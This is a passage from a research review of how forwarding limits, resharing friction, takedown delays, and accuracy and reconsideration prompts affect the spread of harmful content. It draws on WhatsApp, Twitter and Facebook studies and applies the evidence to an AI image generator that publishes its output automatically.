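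The simulation's design also guaranteed part of the result. Infected users never lost interest, and each main run continued until everyone was infected, so a limit could change only how long that took. In a more realistic version, the message died after a fixed number of rounds. A message that lasted 100 rounds exposed more than half of the users, and one that lasted 150 rounds usually infected almost all of them. But the published runs of this version all used a limit of five groups, so they don't show how much larger the final audience would be under a looser limit.

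A delay is still useful if someone acts during it. De Freitas Melo and colleagues suggest that WhatsApp could identify a fast-spreading message while it is still spreading and disable forwarding for it. To estimate how much time that would leave, they added waiting times, some taken from the real images. With one set of waiting times, the message exposed 60% of the Indian users in the first 200 minutes. In Indonesia, it took more than two weeks to infect 80% of users. The study covers only public political groups, and most WhatsApp conversations are private, so these times may not hold for the app as a whole.

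### Limits on distance and their effect on accuracy

Forwarding limits might also make the messages that people receive more accurate. *Learning through the grapevine and the impact of the breadth and depth* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2022) studies networks in which messages change, by accident or on purpose, as people relay them. It compares limits on *depth* (how many times people can relay a message) with limits on *breadth* (how many people each person can send it to).

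In one worked example, a claim starts out true, and each time someone relays it there is a 15% chance that a true version becomes false. False versions never become true again. The probability that a message is still true is 52% (0.85⁴) after four relays and 44% after five. The most distant sources therefore do more harm than good, and they are also the most numerous, because each person hears from three others, who each hear from three more. Without limits, a person at the end of these chains receives 58 true messages and 63 false ones. A limit on depth that blocks the most distant sources leaves 22 true and 18 false. A limit on breadth that has everyone hear from two others instead of three leaves 19 true and 12 false.

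Both limits turn a false majority into a true one without anyone judging what is true. They also remove well over half of the true messages, which is a serious loss if people need to hear something only once. Jackson and colleagues recommend limiting depth where possible, because this makes a limit on breadth unnecessary. A limit on breadth is easier to apply on encrypted services, where the platform may be unable to follow a message from person to person. The limit on breadth that maximises true messages minus false ones keeps the expected number of successful relays per person at or below 1. This is close to the condition R ≤ 1, although the aim here is accuracy rather than a smaller audience.

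The improvement in accuracy depends on messages changing along the way, and on changes in one direction being more common than in the other. Text does change; Jackson and colleagues cite a meme with more than 470,000 reposts and over 100,000 variants. Images usually circulate unaltered, which is why de Freitas Melo's team chose to track them. A generated picture of an explosion that never happened is false from the first post, so a forwarding limit helps only by reducing its reach. The same is true of an intimate image, because its harm doesn't depend on accuracy.

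### Friction before resharing

Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2023), in *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*, examine whether friction can change which posts spread as well as how many. They simulate 1,000 users, each with a feed of the 15 most recent posts from the accounts they follow. Each time a user acts, they are equally likely to write a new post or reshare one from their feed. Every post has one score for quality and another for how engaging it is, and users normally choose what to reshare by the second score. Friction, in the form of a message or a short quiz, stops a fraction of reshares.

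Friction alone reduced the number of posts but didn't raise their average quality. This follows from the setup, because friction stops good and bad posts equally often and the two scores are unrelated. The results changed when users could learn from one interruption to choose posts by quality in future. If friction stopped 10% of reshares and users always applied what they had learned, average quality rose by more than a third. The gain was smaller if they applied it half the time. Stopping more than 10% of reshares didn't improve quality further, because users who had learned to choose well then had fewer chances to do so.

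Even under good conditions, quality had only a weak influence on popularity. The correlation between them reached at most 0.139, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that better posts always spread further. The learning is an assumption, which Jahn and colleagues propose to test with a field experiment.

Friction in this model applies only to resharing, so the model is a poor guide to a generator that publishes automatically, where a message shown before the first post might prevent the whole cascade. If friction stops 10% of reshares of a harmful image and R is 0.9, the formula predicts that the cascade's size will fall from 10 to 5.3. If the same friction stops 10% of first posts instead, the total falls by 10% whatever R is. To match the effect of friction on resharing, a safeguard before the first post would have to stop 47% of posts when R is 0.9, but only 9% when R is 0.5.

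### Speed and removal

The formula 1/(1 − R) doesn't include time, so a cascade of ten shares counts the same whether it takes an hour or a month. Speed matters when somebody tries to intervene, because removing a post can't undo the views it has already had. Schneider and Rizoiu measure speed by a post's *half-life*, the time it takes to generate half of its direct reactions. They cite estimates of 24 minutes for Twitter, 105 minutes for Facebook, 20 hours for Instagram and 8.8 days for YouTube.

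A constant rate of 300 views an hour therefore describes a fast network poorly. Suppose a post will eventually get 7,200 views, and that views arrive on the same schedule as reactions. With a half-life of 24 minutes, the post would have 3,600 views after 24 minutes, compared with 120 at the constant rate.

Schneider and Rizoiu calculate what share of harmful posts removal prevents by replacing R with the number of direct reshares a post causes before moderators take it down. They assume that moderators also remove every harmful reshare after the same delay. Removal after 24 hours prevented 29% of the harmful posts in a typical cascade for #climatescam, where the median half-life was 7.5 minutes, and 13% for #americafirst, where it was 14 minutes. These figures count posts, not views, and would be lower if moderators missed some of the reshares.

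In this model, removal after a day still prevents some spread even though half of the reactions come within minutes, because a small share of reactions arrives very late and each reshare that removal prevents would have led to others. For #climatescam, the published figures imply that removal lowers R only from 0.75 to about 0.65, but this shrinks the expected cascade from 4 posts to 2.8. Late removal is therefore most useful for content with a high R, provided that moderators also find the copies.

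Platforms often take much longer than a day to remove illegal posts. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimates the average time between posting and removal for posts from 2024 that platforms removed as illegal, using a European Union database in which platforms report their moderation decisions. The average was about 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. For non-consensual intimate images on TikTok, the average was also 6 days. The study excludes X because its data showed suspicious patterns. Platforms classify more than 99% of the content they moderate as a breach of their own rules rather than as illegal, so these delays describe a small and possibly unusual part of moderation.

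Truong and colleagues simulated the removal of illegal content on a network of about 10,000 accounts taken from Twitter data. Removing it after an average of less than nine hours cut exposure by at least 95%. Removing it after one day cut exposure by about 60%, and removing it after more than 46 days made almost no difference.

The 60% is hard to compare with Schneider and Rizoiu's 13% and 29% because the two models treat a one-day delay differently. In Truong and colleagues' simulation, one day is an average, so about half of illegal posts disappear within 17 hours, and removing a post deletes it from every feed at once. Schneider and Rizoiu leave every post up for the full 24 hours and give each reshare its own 24 hours. To use either estimate, an evaluator needs to know both the platform's average removal delay and how it handles copies.

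Responding faster to complaints would remove only part of the delay. Most platforms report a median response time of less than 24 hours after being notified, so Truong and colleagues conclude that much of the delay comes before anyone detects or reports the content. A social network that logs the output of its own image generator could avoid that part of the delay.

Instant publication means that any check must either finish before the image appears or run while people are already looking at it. Suppose an automatic check takes five minutes and catches a harmful image. If the network holds the image until the check finishes, only the requester could see it. If the network publishes the image before checking it, everyone who opens the thread in those five minutes sees it, and some may save a copy. Although the model and the check are the same in both cases, a failure rate that counted the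 image as blocked would be accurate only for the product that holds the image.

### Feedback and unmeasured behaviour

Spread can also affect future models, if developers train them on material that earlier models helped to produce. Bos and Bosi (2026) model this feedback in *AI Contagion in Social Networks* using two quantities, the average distortion in what people believe and the distortion in what AI systems produce. In each period, people retain and pass on a fraction m of the existing distortion, and AI adds b units of distortion for each unit in its own output. The AI systems then retrain partly on what people believe. Errors die out if m + b is less than 1 and grow if it is more than 1. With invented values of 0.84 for m and 0.24 for b, the sum is 1.08 and errors grow. Filtering out a little over a third of the AI's errors would bring the sum below 1, but if m alone were above 1,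 no amount of filtering would be enough. The model is purely theoretical, and because it tracks only averages for a whole society, it can't help compare two ways of offering an image generator.

All of these simulations depend on assumptions about how people behave, and running them more often can't show whether those assumptions are right. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that users in their model don't change what they post when removal becomes faster, although real users often do. Someone who reaches a forwarding limit can send the message again to another five groups or switch to a different app. The results WhatsApp reported after introducing its limits are more direct evidence of how people respond, since they come from real users. Jahn and colleagues had to choose what fraction of reshares their friction would stop and how often users would learn from it. Finding the real values requires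 experiments in which some people see a prompt before they share and others don't.

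## Randomised experiments on prompts before posting and sharing

In these experiments, a researcher shows a message to randomly chosen users before they post or share, then compares their behaviour with other users'. Random selection makes the groups alike in other respects, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the message. A *reconsideration prompt* asks a user to review something before posting or sharing it. An *accuracy prompt* draws a user's attention to whether content is true. Other trials use warnings that an act is illegal or hurts someone.

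Hardly any of these trials involve a generative model. Participants post their own words, share other people's posts or search for existing material, whereas a user of Grok's public account asks for an image that Grok then generates and publishes.

### Twitter's reconsideration prompt

Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and several other platforms have asked users to reconsider offensive comments but have not published detailed results. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) gives detailed results for Twitter, where all three worked at the time. The prompt appeared when a user pressed send on an offensive reply. It showed the reply and let the user send it unchanged, edit it or delete it. Nobody else could see the reply until the user sent it.

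An automatic classifier chose which replies triggered the prompt. It covered only replies in English, and no user saw more than two prompts a day. Before the experiment, the researchers had people rate 1,929 replies that would have triggered the prompt. A majority of raters judged the reply toxic in 95% of cases, so the prompt would rarely have appeared without reason.

The experiment ran for six weeks, from 26 February to 8 April 2021. When a user first wrote a qualifying reply, the system randomly assigned them to see prompts throughout the experiment or not at all. Half of the 219,052 users went into each group. The prompted users wrote 212,848 qualifying replies, of which they sent 69% unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%.

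Many of the revisions did not make the reply less offensive. The researchers compared the original and final text of 100 edited replies. Users had removed a swear word or an insult from 37 of them, left 60 as offensive as before and made 3 worse. Some users had only put asterisks into a swear word, and 23 of the edits changed nothing of substance. If that sample is typical, users toned down about 8% of all prompted replies. They cancelled another 9%, so the prompt led users to tone down or cancel about one reply in six.

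Prompted users sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies in total over the six weeks, an average of 5.80 each compared with 6.20 in the unprompted group. This reduction is smaller than one in six mainly because most offensive replies didn't qualify for a prompt. Users in the unprompted group wrote only about 2.1 each that met all the conditions, which included the limit of two prompts a day. Showing the prompt more often might have prevented more offensive replies, but users cancelled 11% of replies at the first prompt and a smaller share at each later one.

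Some of the fall came from changes in what people wrote afterwards. Compared with the unprompted group, 4.3% fewer prompted users wrote a second qualifying reply, and 12.9% fewer reached a fifth. (The paper's discussion gives 20% for the fifth, which doesn't match its results table.) But the same classifier triggered the prompts and counted the offensive replies, so users who had learned to disguise their insults from it would have been counted as writing fewer. Disguised insults are a harder way to explain the difference in how people outside the experiment responded. Of their responses to prompted users' replies, 2.9% were offensive, compared with 3.1% for the unprompted group.

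The prompt didn't discourage conversation, since the total number of replies barely changed. Users who triggered five or more prompts during the experiment cancelled 11% of replies at their first prompt, the same share as users who triggered only one, so the prompt initially worked about as well on repeat offenders.

People often confuse these results with figures from an earlier test. According to NHPR's *Want To Send A Mean Tweet?* (2021), Twitter reported that 34% of people revised or withheld their reply when prompted, and that they wrote about 11% fewer offensive replies in future. These company figures come from a year of tests that began in 2020. Twitter acknowledged that early versions sometimes interrupted sarcasm and friendly banter. The 34% is close to the 31% that users cancelled or revised in the later experiment, but neither figure measures a reduction in offensive posts, because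 both include edits that made no difference to how offensive the post was. Responses may also vary between countries. Twitter reported that users changed or deleted prompted replies over 30% of the time in the United States and about 47% of the time in Brazil.

### Clicks, warnings and fact-checks compared

Users usually write their own offensive replies, but people who share false news pass on a claim that they may or may not believe. A prompt could therefore work by changing their belief, by making them care more about accuracy or just by making sharing a nuisance. *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth* (Guriev, Henry and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment designed to separate these explanations.

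In a randomised experiment during the 2022 US midterm campaign, 3,501 American Twitter users saw four political tweets. Two were true, including one about applications for student debt relief, and two were false, including one claiming that the Supreme Court had voted to ban condoms. Participants could then share one tweet from their own account, or none. One group made this choice immediately. A second learned that sharing would require an extra confirmation click. A third saw a warning to think carefully because a lot of false news was circulating. A fourth could read fact-checks of the two false tweets. The fifth had to rate the accuracy and political slant of all four tweets before choosing.

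| Measure | Change in sharing of false tweets | Change in sharing of true tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Extra confirmation click | −3.6 points | none |
| Warning about false news | −11.5 points | +8.1 points |
| Offer of fact-checks | −13.6 points | −7.8 points |
| Rating the tweets first | −14.1 points | no significant change |

The changes are in percentage points. With no intervention, 28.0% of participants chose to share a false tweet and 29.7% a true one. Relative to these rates, the warning cut the sharing of false tweets by about 41% and raised the sharing of true ones by about 27%, with no significant effect on total sharing. Fact-checks reduced the sharing of false tweets slightly more, but they also reduced the sharing of true ones.

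To explain the differences, Guriev and colleagues built a model in which the benefit a user gets from sharing a tweet is

U = a + b·t + c·p + d·t·p

Here t is how likely the user thinks the tweet is to be true, p is how well it fits their politics, and a is its general appeal. The b term reflects the user's reputation for being well informed, which sharing true tweets protects. The terms with p capture the wish to persuade others and to signal loyalty to a party. When Guriev and colleagues fitted the model to participants' choices, b, c and d were all positive. People preferred to share tweets they believed and tweets that suited their side, especially tweets that met both conditions.

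A measure can lower t for a false tweet, increase the weight b that users give to accuracy, or make sharing take more effort. Changes in belief explained almost none of the change in sharing, even for fact-checks, which only slightly lowered participants' estimates that the false tweets were true. All four measures made users more concerned about their reputation, which raises the sharing of true tweets and lowers the sharing of false ones. All four also added some effort, which lowers both. The warning increased concern about reputation the most and added very little effort. Reading fact-checks took more time and thought, and for true tweets this outweighed the gain in sharing from concern about reputation. With the extra click, the two effects on true tweets roughly cancelled out.

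Guriev and colleagues conclude that a cheap automatic flag might work better than expensive fact-checking, because the reminder matters more than the information. They infer this from their model, and the experiment didn't include such a flag. The rise in true sharing also deserves some caution, because participants could pick only one tweet, so someone who gave up a false tweet could easily switch to a true one. On a real feed, they could share both or keep scrolling.

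The experiment also showed a wide gap between wanting to share a tweet and sharing it. In the group with no measure, 57.7% of participants said in the survey that they wanted to share a tweet, but only 13.9% clicked the retweet button on the next page and 11.3% finished the retweet on Twitter. About four in five of those who wanted to share dropped out over these two steps. Some may have stopped only because they were being paid to take the survey and didn't want to leave it, but the drop suggests that a little extra effort stops a lot of half-hearted sharing.

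The effects in the table all refer to the first choice. The 3.6 points for the extra click therefore measure how people reacted to hearing about a confirmation step, and anyone who gave up at the confirmation itself still counted as sharing. This makes the figure a poor guide to the effect of an extra click on a live platform, such as the step Twitter added to its retweet button in 2020.

Making people explain their judgements has similar effects to making them rate tweets. In a 2020 experiment by the psychologist Lisa Fazio, which Guriev and colleagues summarise, some participants had to explain how they knew a headline was true or false before saying whether they would share it. Of these, 39% said they were at least somewhat likely to share one or more false headlines, compared with 57% of other participants. The figures for "extremely likely" were 17% and 24%. Explaining did not affect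 intentions to share true headlines. Participants only said what they would share, and explaining takes far more effort than a click, so a platform that required an explanation for every post would probably lose users.

### Accuracy prompts in surveys and on platforms

Accuracy prompts require much less of participants. In the standard version, a participant judges whether a single headline is accurate and then says which other headlines they would share. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021), Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and colleagues argued that most people would rather not share falsehoods, but social media distracts them from considering whether something is true. They also tested the idea outside surveys by sending private messages to Twitter users who had shared low-quality news, and these users then shared higher-quality news.

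Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, combined 20 survey experiments that their own group ran between 2017 and 2020, with a total of 26,863 participants. The prompts lowered people's intention to share false headlines by 10%. Their review *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* reports that the same experiments showed a 72% increase in "sharing discernment", the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines. The second figure is much larger because the gap was small to begin with. For example, if people would share 30% of true headlines and 25% of false ones, cutting the 25% by a tenth would widen the gap from 5 points to 7.5, a 50% increase in discernment. The 10% figure is the relevant one for estimating how much harmful content spreads.

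Other groups have found weaker effects. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated an experiment on COVID-19 headlines with 701 people and found no effect. They found a small effect after adding another 882 people. Calianos, Seo and colleagues, in *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment*, tested the prompt on 785 people who shared political news online. Discernment rose by 0.14 on a six-point scale, but the result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The prompt had no effect in a broader sample that included people who never share political news.

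Survey answers carry some information about behaviour. Calianos and colleagues cite evidence that headlines people say they would share also get shared more on Twitter. That supports using surveys to rank content, but it doesn't establish that a 10% fall in sharing intentions means a 10% fall in actual sharing.

The best evidence on actual sharing comes from two advertising campaigns. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that researchers at Meta ran on 33 million American Facebook users in early 2023. Over three weeks, half of the users each saw about three adverts that encouraged them to think about accuracy, in place of ordinary adverts. The researchers then checked whether each user shared any misinformation in the hour after the first advert. They used flags from fact-checkers, a panel of users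 and an automatic classifier as evidence of misinformation.

In the previous week, 93.5% of the sample had shared no misinformation, so most people had no such sharing to reduce. Among the rest, the advert lowered the probability of sharing misinformation within the hour by 2.6% and had no significant effect on their other posts. Over the full three weeks, the researchers detected no effect on misinformation, so a single advert probably worked for little longer than the visit in which the user saw it.

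An academic team tested showing the message repeatedly on Twitter. They targeted 75,763 active users who had recently shared links to low-quality sites, conspiracy theories or hashtags from a Canadian anti-vaccination protest. Half were meant to receive about three adverts a day for at least eight days, drawn from 50 videos so that users wouldn't learn to ignore them. This half shared 3.7% less low-quality content than the others. Only about 60% of them saw an advert, and the estimated reduction for those who did was 6.3%. The effect didn't fade during the campaign. A fourth trial on less active users, who hadn't shared such content recently, found no effect, and neither did an analysis that pooled all four trials.

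Lin and colleagues give several reasons why these effects are smaller than in surveys. Every survey participant sees the prompt, whereas social media users can scroll past an advert, and on a platform nobody can identify false content with certainty. A message that blocks the screen would be harder to ignore, so the adverts may understate what a prompt at the moment of sharing could do. But measurements on live platforms can also overstate effects. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behavior* reports two advertising campaigns on 967,640 users of Twitter (also called X), using a video about emotional manipulation. It found no meaningful change in sharing, but measuring one hour, six hours or a day after the advert could produce statistically significant effects in opposite directions. That is a reason not to rely heavily on a 2.6% fall within one particular hour, even in a sample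 of millions.

Even with better delivery, accuracy prompts can reduce sharing only to the extent that people can already tell the content is false. Someone who believes a false story has no reason to hold it back, and someone who spreads it on purpose already knows it is false. Pennycook and Rand say they don't know how well the prompts would work on "super-spreaders", the small number of users who share a great deal of misinformation, because they can't tell whether any took part in their surveys.

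### Warnings to people looking for abusive images

A separate line of research tests warnings on determined users, in this case people who are looking for illegal or exploitative sexual images. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, built a men's fitness website and put an advert on it for a fake pornography site. The advert offered free access to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. Between August 2019 and March 2020, 528 people clicked on it without knowing that they were in an experiment. Most of them were probably Australian men between 18 and 32.

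Some participants went straight to the fake site's front page. The others first saw a full-screen warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. The warning was either text alone or text with a short animation of a man being arrested. Of those who saw no warning, 60% clicked "enter", compared with 43% of those who saw the text alone and 38% of those who also saw the animation. The difference between the two warnings was small enough to be due to chance. In an earlier trial by the same team, which used an advert for "barely legal" pornography, warnings about the law or police monitoring cut the share who tried to enter from 73% to 50%.

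These effects are large compared with those of accuracy prompts, and they concern behaviour, though only a click. Anyone who clicked "enter" got a message about maintenance, so nobody uploaded a picture, and some participants may only have been curious about the site. The control group saw no extra screen, so the trial can't separate the effect of the warning's words from the effect of having an extra page to click through.

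Of the people who saw the text warning, 55% continued to the front page. Of those who continued, 78% clicked "enter", compared with 64% of the people who arrived without a warning. This suggests that the people who gave up after the warning were less committed than those who continued.

Research on people searching for child sexual abuse material gives some idea of how a more determined group responds. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) studied Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web, which users can reach only with software that hides their identity. Ahmia blocks searches for such material and shows a warning with a link to an anonymous self-help programme. Over 140 days in 2025, more than 3 million searches triggered the warning. During the second half of that period, the researchers rotated nine versions of the message daily, and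 on every tenth day chose between them at random.

The share of warnings that led to a click on the help link rose from 8.73% before the campaign to 15.67% during it. Messages about the harm to children worked best, and all the persuasive messages did better than a neutral one. Part of the overall rise may be due to a new page layout that put the link first. The results suggest wording matters even to people who have gone to some trouble to hide, but a click on a help link doesn't show that anyone stopped looking elsewhere.

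Two evaluations on ordinary websites come closer to measuring that. According to Ó Ciardha and colleagues, a warning and chatbot on Pornhub in the United Kingdom intercepted 2.8 million users, and 82% of them made no further search for abuse material in the same session. Some would have stopped anyway, so 82% is not the effect of the warning. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a change in Google's warning, from a message about reporting such material to one about the consequences of searching for it and where to get help. It compares the change in user behaviour where the new message appeared with the change where the old one remained. The estimated reduction is 3.8 percentage points in an outcome that Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe as users triggering the warning again within a session. Because both versions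 were warnings, this estimate measures the gain from better wording, not the effect of having a warning at all.

None of these studies could follow users to other websites, so they can't rule out displacement. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* describes displacement to other forums after the large deepfake site MrDeepfakes closed in 2025.

### Trials on AI-made content

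Most trials that deal directly with AI-made content test how labels affect the audience. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), participants judged 24 simulated social media posts whose images had correct AI labels, wrong ones or none. The experiment measured whether they believed the posts, not whether they would share them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people who read a message labelled as AI-written were about as willing to share it as people who saw it with a human label or no label. A label identifies where a message came from, which gives people little reason not to share it if they agree with it.

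*Deepfake/Real Harms*, a preprint on sexual deepfakes of real people, comes closest to a trial on people who make abusive images. It reports three experiments with 1,628 participants, including people from groups that are more likely to create or share such material. The participants spent about ten minutes on three scenarios that encouraged empathy with victims and corrected common myths, such as the idea that a fake image can't hurt anyone. Afterwards they believed the myths less, but their intentions to watch, share or create sexual deepfakes fell only in part. The effect on intentions to watch was still detectable between a week and a month later.

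University College Cork's *World-first tool reduces harmful engagement with AI-generated explicit images* (2026) presented the exercise in January as one response to the controversy over Grok. It could be useful as a lesson in schools, but it is too long to serve as a prompt, since a person who wants a picture within seconds won't sit through ten minutes of scenarios. Stated intentions are also weak evidence when participants know the acceptable answer. Shorter messages are in development. *Think Twice Before You Search* offers designs for warnings to people who search for intimate images shared without consent, whether real or AI-generated.

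No published trial seems to have randomly assigned users of an image generator to see a prompt before the system made or published a picture.

### Applying the results to a generator

On a social network with a generator, the evidence applies best to resharing, because a person who reshares a generated picture is in much the same position as a participant in the accuracy trials. The size of the effect is very uncertain, however. Suppose a false image has an R of 0.9, which gives an expected cascade of 10 shares. If a warning cut every reshare by 41%, as in the survey by Guriev and colleagues, the cascade would shrink to 2.1. A cut of 2.6%, as on Facebook, would leave it at 8.1. An evaluator who used the survey figure could conclude that a prompt had nearly solved the problem.

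An accuracy prompt makes little sense for the first post, because someone who asks for a picture of an invented explosion knows it didn't happen. It also doesn't suit an intimate image, whose harm doesn't depend on accuracy. The finding about reputation may not apply either. Twitter users in the 2022 experiment were choosing what to post under their own names, whereas a picture from a public generator appears under the generator's name. The user's request is also public, so some embarrassment remains, but onlookers may attribute the picture to the generator.

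Reconsideration prompts and legal warnings are better suited to requests, but their effects vary widely. In the earlier invented example, 100 harmful images a day came from the public account and 5 from the private app. If a prompt stopped 9% of the account's images, which is the share of replies that Twitter users cancelled, 91 would remain. If it worked as well as the better of Prichard and colleagues' two warnings, which cut clicks by 37%, 63 would remain. In both cases the public account would still release far more harmful images than the private app, because automatic publication removes several steps and a prompt restores only one.

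When the prompt appears could matter as much as its wording. Twitter users could reread the exact words they were about to post, but a person asking for a picture hasn't seen it yet and may not realise how realistic or degrading it will be. The platform could generate the picture, show it only to the requester and ask whether to publish it. That would be closer to Twitter's experiment, but the account would no longer publish automatically, so the platform would be changing the distribution channel as well as adding a prompt. The requester would also have a picture whose creation may already be a harm.

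A system also has to detect a harmful request before it can show a prompt, and once it has, it could refuse the request instead. Twitter had reason to prompt users rather than block their replies, because much of the language was unpleasant but broke no rule. The same reasoning favours prompts for ambiguous requests, such as a realistic picture of a politician that might be satire or a hoax. But a request to undress a named classmate isn't ambiguous, and refusing it prevents the image, whereas a prompt lets through everyone who clicks "continue".

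A system can fail to detect requests that should trigger a prompt, just as it can fail to detect those it should refuse. Civitai, a website where users post requests for AI-made content, displays an alert on some requests for the likeness of a real person. According to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), the alert was missing from 41.7% of the sexual requests for real people and 14.4% of the others. A prompt that deters 10% of the users who see it would prevent about 6% of the relevant requests if it appeared on 58% of them.

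Users might also learn to get around a prompt. Most edits by Twitter users left their replies just as offensive, and rewording a request to an image generator takes only a few seconds. Users would also learn from each prompt something about which words trigger it. Twitter users grew used to the prompts even with a limit of two a day, and heavy users of a generator may make dozens of requests a day.

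The effect of a prompt will therefore depend on who is making the requests. Any users who were imitating others during the surge on Grok's account resemble the Twitter users who decided against a reply, or the men who stopped at a warning. Others had a particular victim in mind, and the trials give little reason to expect that a message would stop them. A company that owns both the generator and the network could find out how many users of each kind it has by showing a prompt to a random half of its users. It would need to count the harmful images each half published, including those from reworded requests, and check whether users who backed out in public then made the same picture in the private app.

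## What happened when platforms limited forwarding and resharing

Platforms have usually limited forwarding or resharing for all their users at once, as WhatsApp and Twitter did. The results show how a huge number of people actually behaved, but there is no unaffected group to compare them with. Meta, which owns Facebook, also took part in a randomised experiment that removed reshared posts from some users' feeds.

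### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp once let users forward a message to up to 256 chats at once. It cut the limit to 20 and then, by 2019, to five. Because groups could then have up to 256 members, forwarding a message to five groups could still reach more than 1,200 people. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, WhatsApp limited the forwarding of "highly forwarded" messages, meaning those that people had already passed on at least five times, to one chat at a time.

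WhatsApp's announcement, reprinted in 9to5Google's *WhatsApp limits message forwarding to prevent spread of COVID-19 misinformation*, credited its earlier limits with a 25% fall in forwards worldwide. Later that month, a spokesperson reported that the one-chat limit had cut the number of highly forwarded messages by 70%. This second figure covers only part of all forwarding. If highly forwarded messages made up a tenth of all forwards, for example, a 70% fall in them would lower the total by only 7%.

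Part of the 70% fall may be simple arithmetic. If everyone who forwarded these messages had been using all five permitted chats, a limit of one would cut forwards by 80% without changing anyone's mind about what to share. Users could also forward a message again to a second chat, and some presumably did. WhatsApp introduced the limit after a significant increase in forwarding, so some of the later fall could have been that increase fading. There was no comparison group to show how much.

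Neither figure shows that false content fell. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them, and its totals don't separate hoaxes from other messages. The company acknowledged that people forward helpful information, funny videos and prayers, and that they had used the app to organise public support for health workers. Digital Trends' *WhatsApp effort to disrupt the spread of misinformation bears fruit* said only that "one has to assume" misleading content had fallen too.

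That assumption is more reasonable for some parts of WhatsApp than for others. De Freitas Melo and colleagues cite a Brazilian fact-checking agency that examined 61 of the most shared images in public political groups and found only 10% of them true. A limit on popular messages would mostly hold back false or misleading pictures in those groups, but it might mostly hold back jokes in a family group. Some users may also have saved a picture and sent it as a new message, which spreads it just as well but doesn't count as a forward.

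Unlike the five-chat limit, the one-chat limit keeps R from exceeding 1 if a message passes only between individuals and nobody forwards it more than once. R can still exceed 1 when people forward the message to groups. In the earlier example, with groups of 60 and one recipient in ten forwarding the message, R was 30 under a limit of five. Under a limit of one, R is 6, so the message keeps spreading.

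### A surge through linked groups in Brazil

An episode in Brazil suggests that WhatsApp's five-chat forwarding limit may do little against a popular hoax. In 2019, when the limit was already in force, the education minister, Abraham Weintraub, defended a 30% cut to university budgets by claiming that campuses were full of debauchery and naked people. Old pictures of nude students, taken out of context, began to circulate on WhatsApp as evidence. Their circulation rose by 950% within 24 hours, according to Poynter (2019), a journalism institute.

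Fabrício Benevenuto, a computer scientist who worked on the study by de Freitas Melo and colleagues, told Poynter that the political groups were better connected than his team had expected. Activists belonged to several groups and carried material between them, forming what Benevenuto called a "backbone" for misinformation. The team had assumed that most people would join only one group, because even one or two produce more messages than anyone can follow. A limit on each forward does little to stop activists from spreading material across groups. If 20 activists each forward a picture to five different groups, it reaches 100 groups in one step.

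*A Hierarchical Network-Oriented Analysis of User Participation in Misinformation Spread on WhatsApp* (2021) also suggests that some groups may have spread more misinformation partly because their members were well connected to other groups. Every week, some misinformation appeared in most of the groups it analysed, and in up to 78% of them.

The Brazilian surge doesn't prove that the limit was useless, because nobody knows how far the pictures would have spread under a limit of 20. A tenfold rise is also less impressive if few copies were circulating beforehand, and a minister's remarks had given people a reason to look for such pictures and share them. In simulations by de Freitas Melo's team, a limit of five delayed highly infectious messages without stopping them, and the episode is consistent with that.

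*Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* (2020) proposes a more selective limit, which would restrict forwarding only for images that fact-checkers have already debunked. This wouldn't affect the prayers and family jokes, but it can't help before a fact-checker has seen the picture. It would therefore work better on old photographs of students, which keep being reused, than on newly generated images, unless the company that runs the generator keeps a digital fingerprint of each output and shares it with the messaging service.

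### Twitter's retweet button

On 20 October 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election, Twitter changed its retweet button. Pressing it now opened a box for adding a comment, which would make the post a "quote tweet", instead of sharing the post immediately. Users could still retweet as before by leaving the box empty, so the change added a small amount of friction to every retweet, whatever its content.

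Twitter's *2020 election update* (2020) reported that retweets fell by 23% and quote tweets rose by 26%, while the two combined fell by 20%. These figures are consistent only if quote tweets made up about 6% of sharing before the change. For every 100 earlier retweets, 23 disappeared and only about two quote tweets were added. The new button mostly reduced sharing and seldom led people to add commentary. Twitter concluded that the overall reduction in sharing had slowed misleading information, which is true only if people also shared fewer misleading posts. It restored the old button on 16 December.

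Ershov and Morales (2024), in *Sharing News Left and Right*, tested whether misleading sources lost more retweets than others after the change. They collected over 160,000 tweets by US news outlets and found that the average number of retweets fell by more than 15%. Every user got the new button, so this before-and-after comparison alone can't separate its effect from everything else that happened in the last weeks of the campaign. Comparing the declines of different outlets is more reliable, because anything that affected them all equally cancels out.

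Ershov and Morales found that outlets that other organisations rated poorly for factual reporting did not lose more retweets than the rest. If anything, they lost fewer. The losses did vary by political slant, with retweets falling by about 20% for liberal outlets and 5% for conservative ones.

The most likely explanation is that conservative users were more willing to ignore the new box. Ershov and Morales checked several others, including automated accounts, the outlets' own criticism of technology companies, and the tone and likely popularity of the outlets' tweets, but none accounted for the gap. Among individual users who shared news, conservatives also changed their behaviour less. As a further check, they looked at college football teams, whose tweets have little to do with politics. The change had less effect on retweets for teams in mainly Republican counties than for teams in Democratic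 ones, which makes the election news of those weeks a less likely explanation for the gap.

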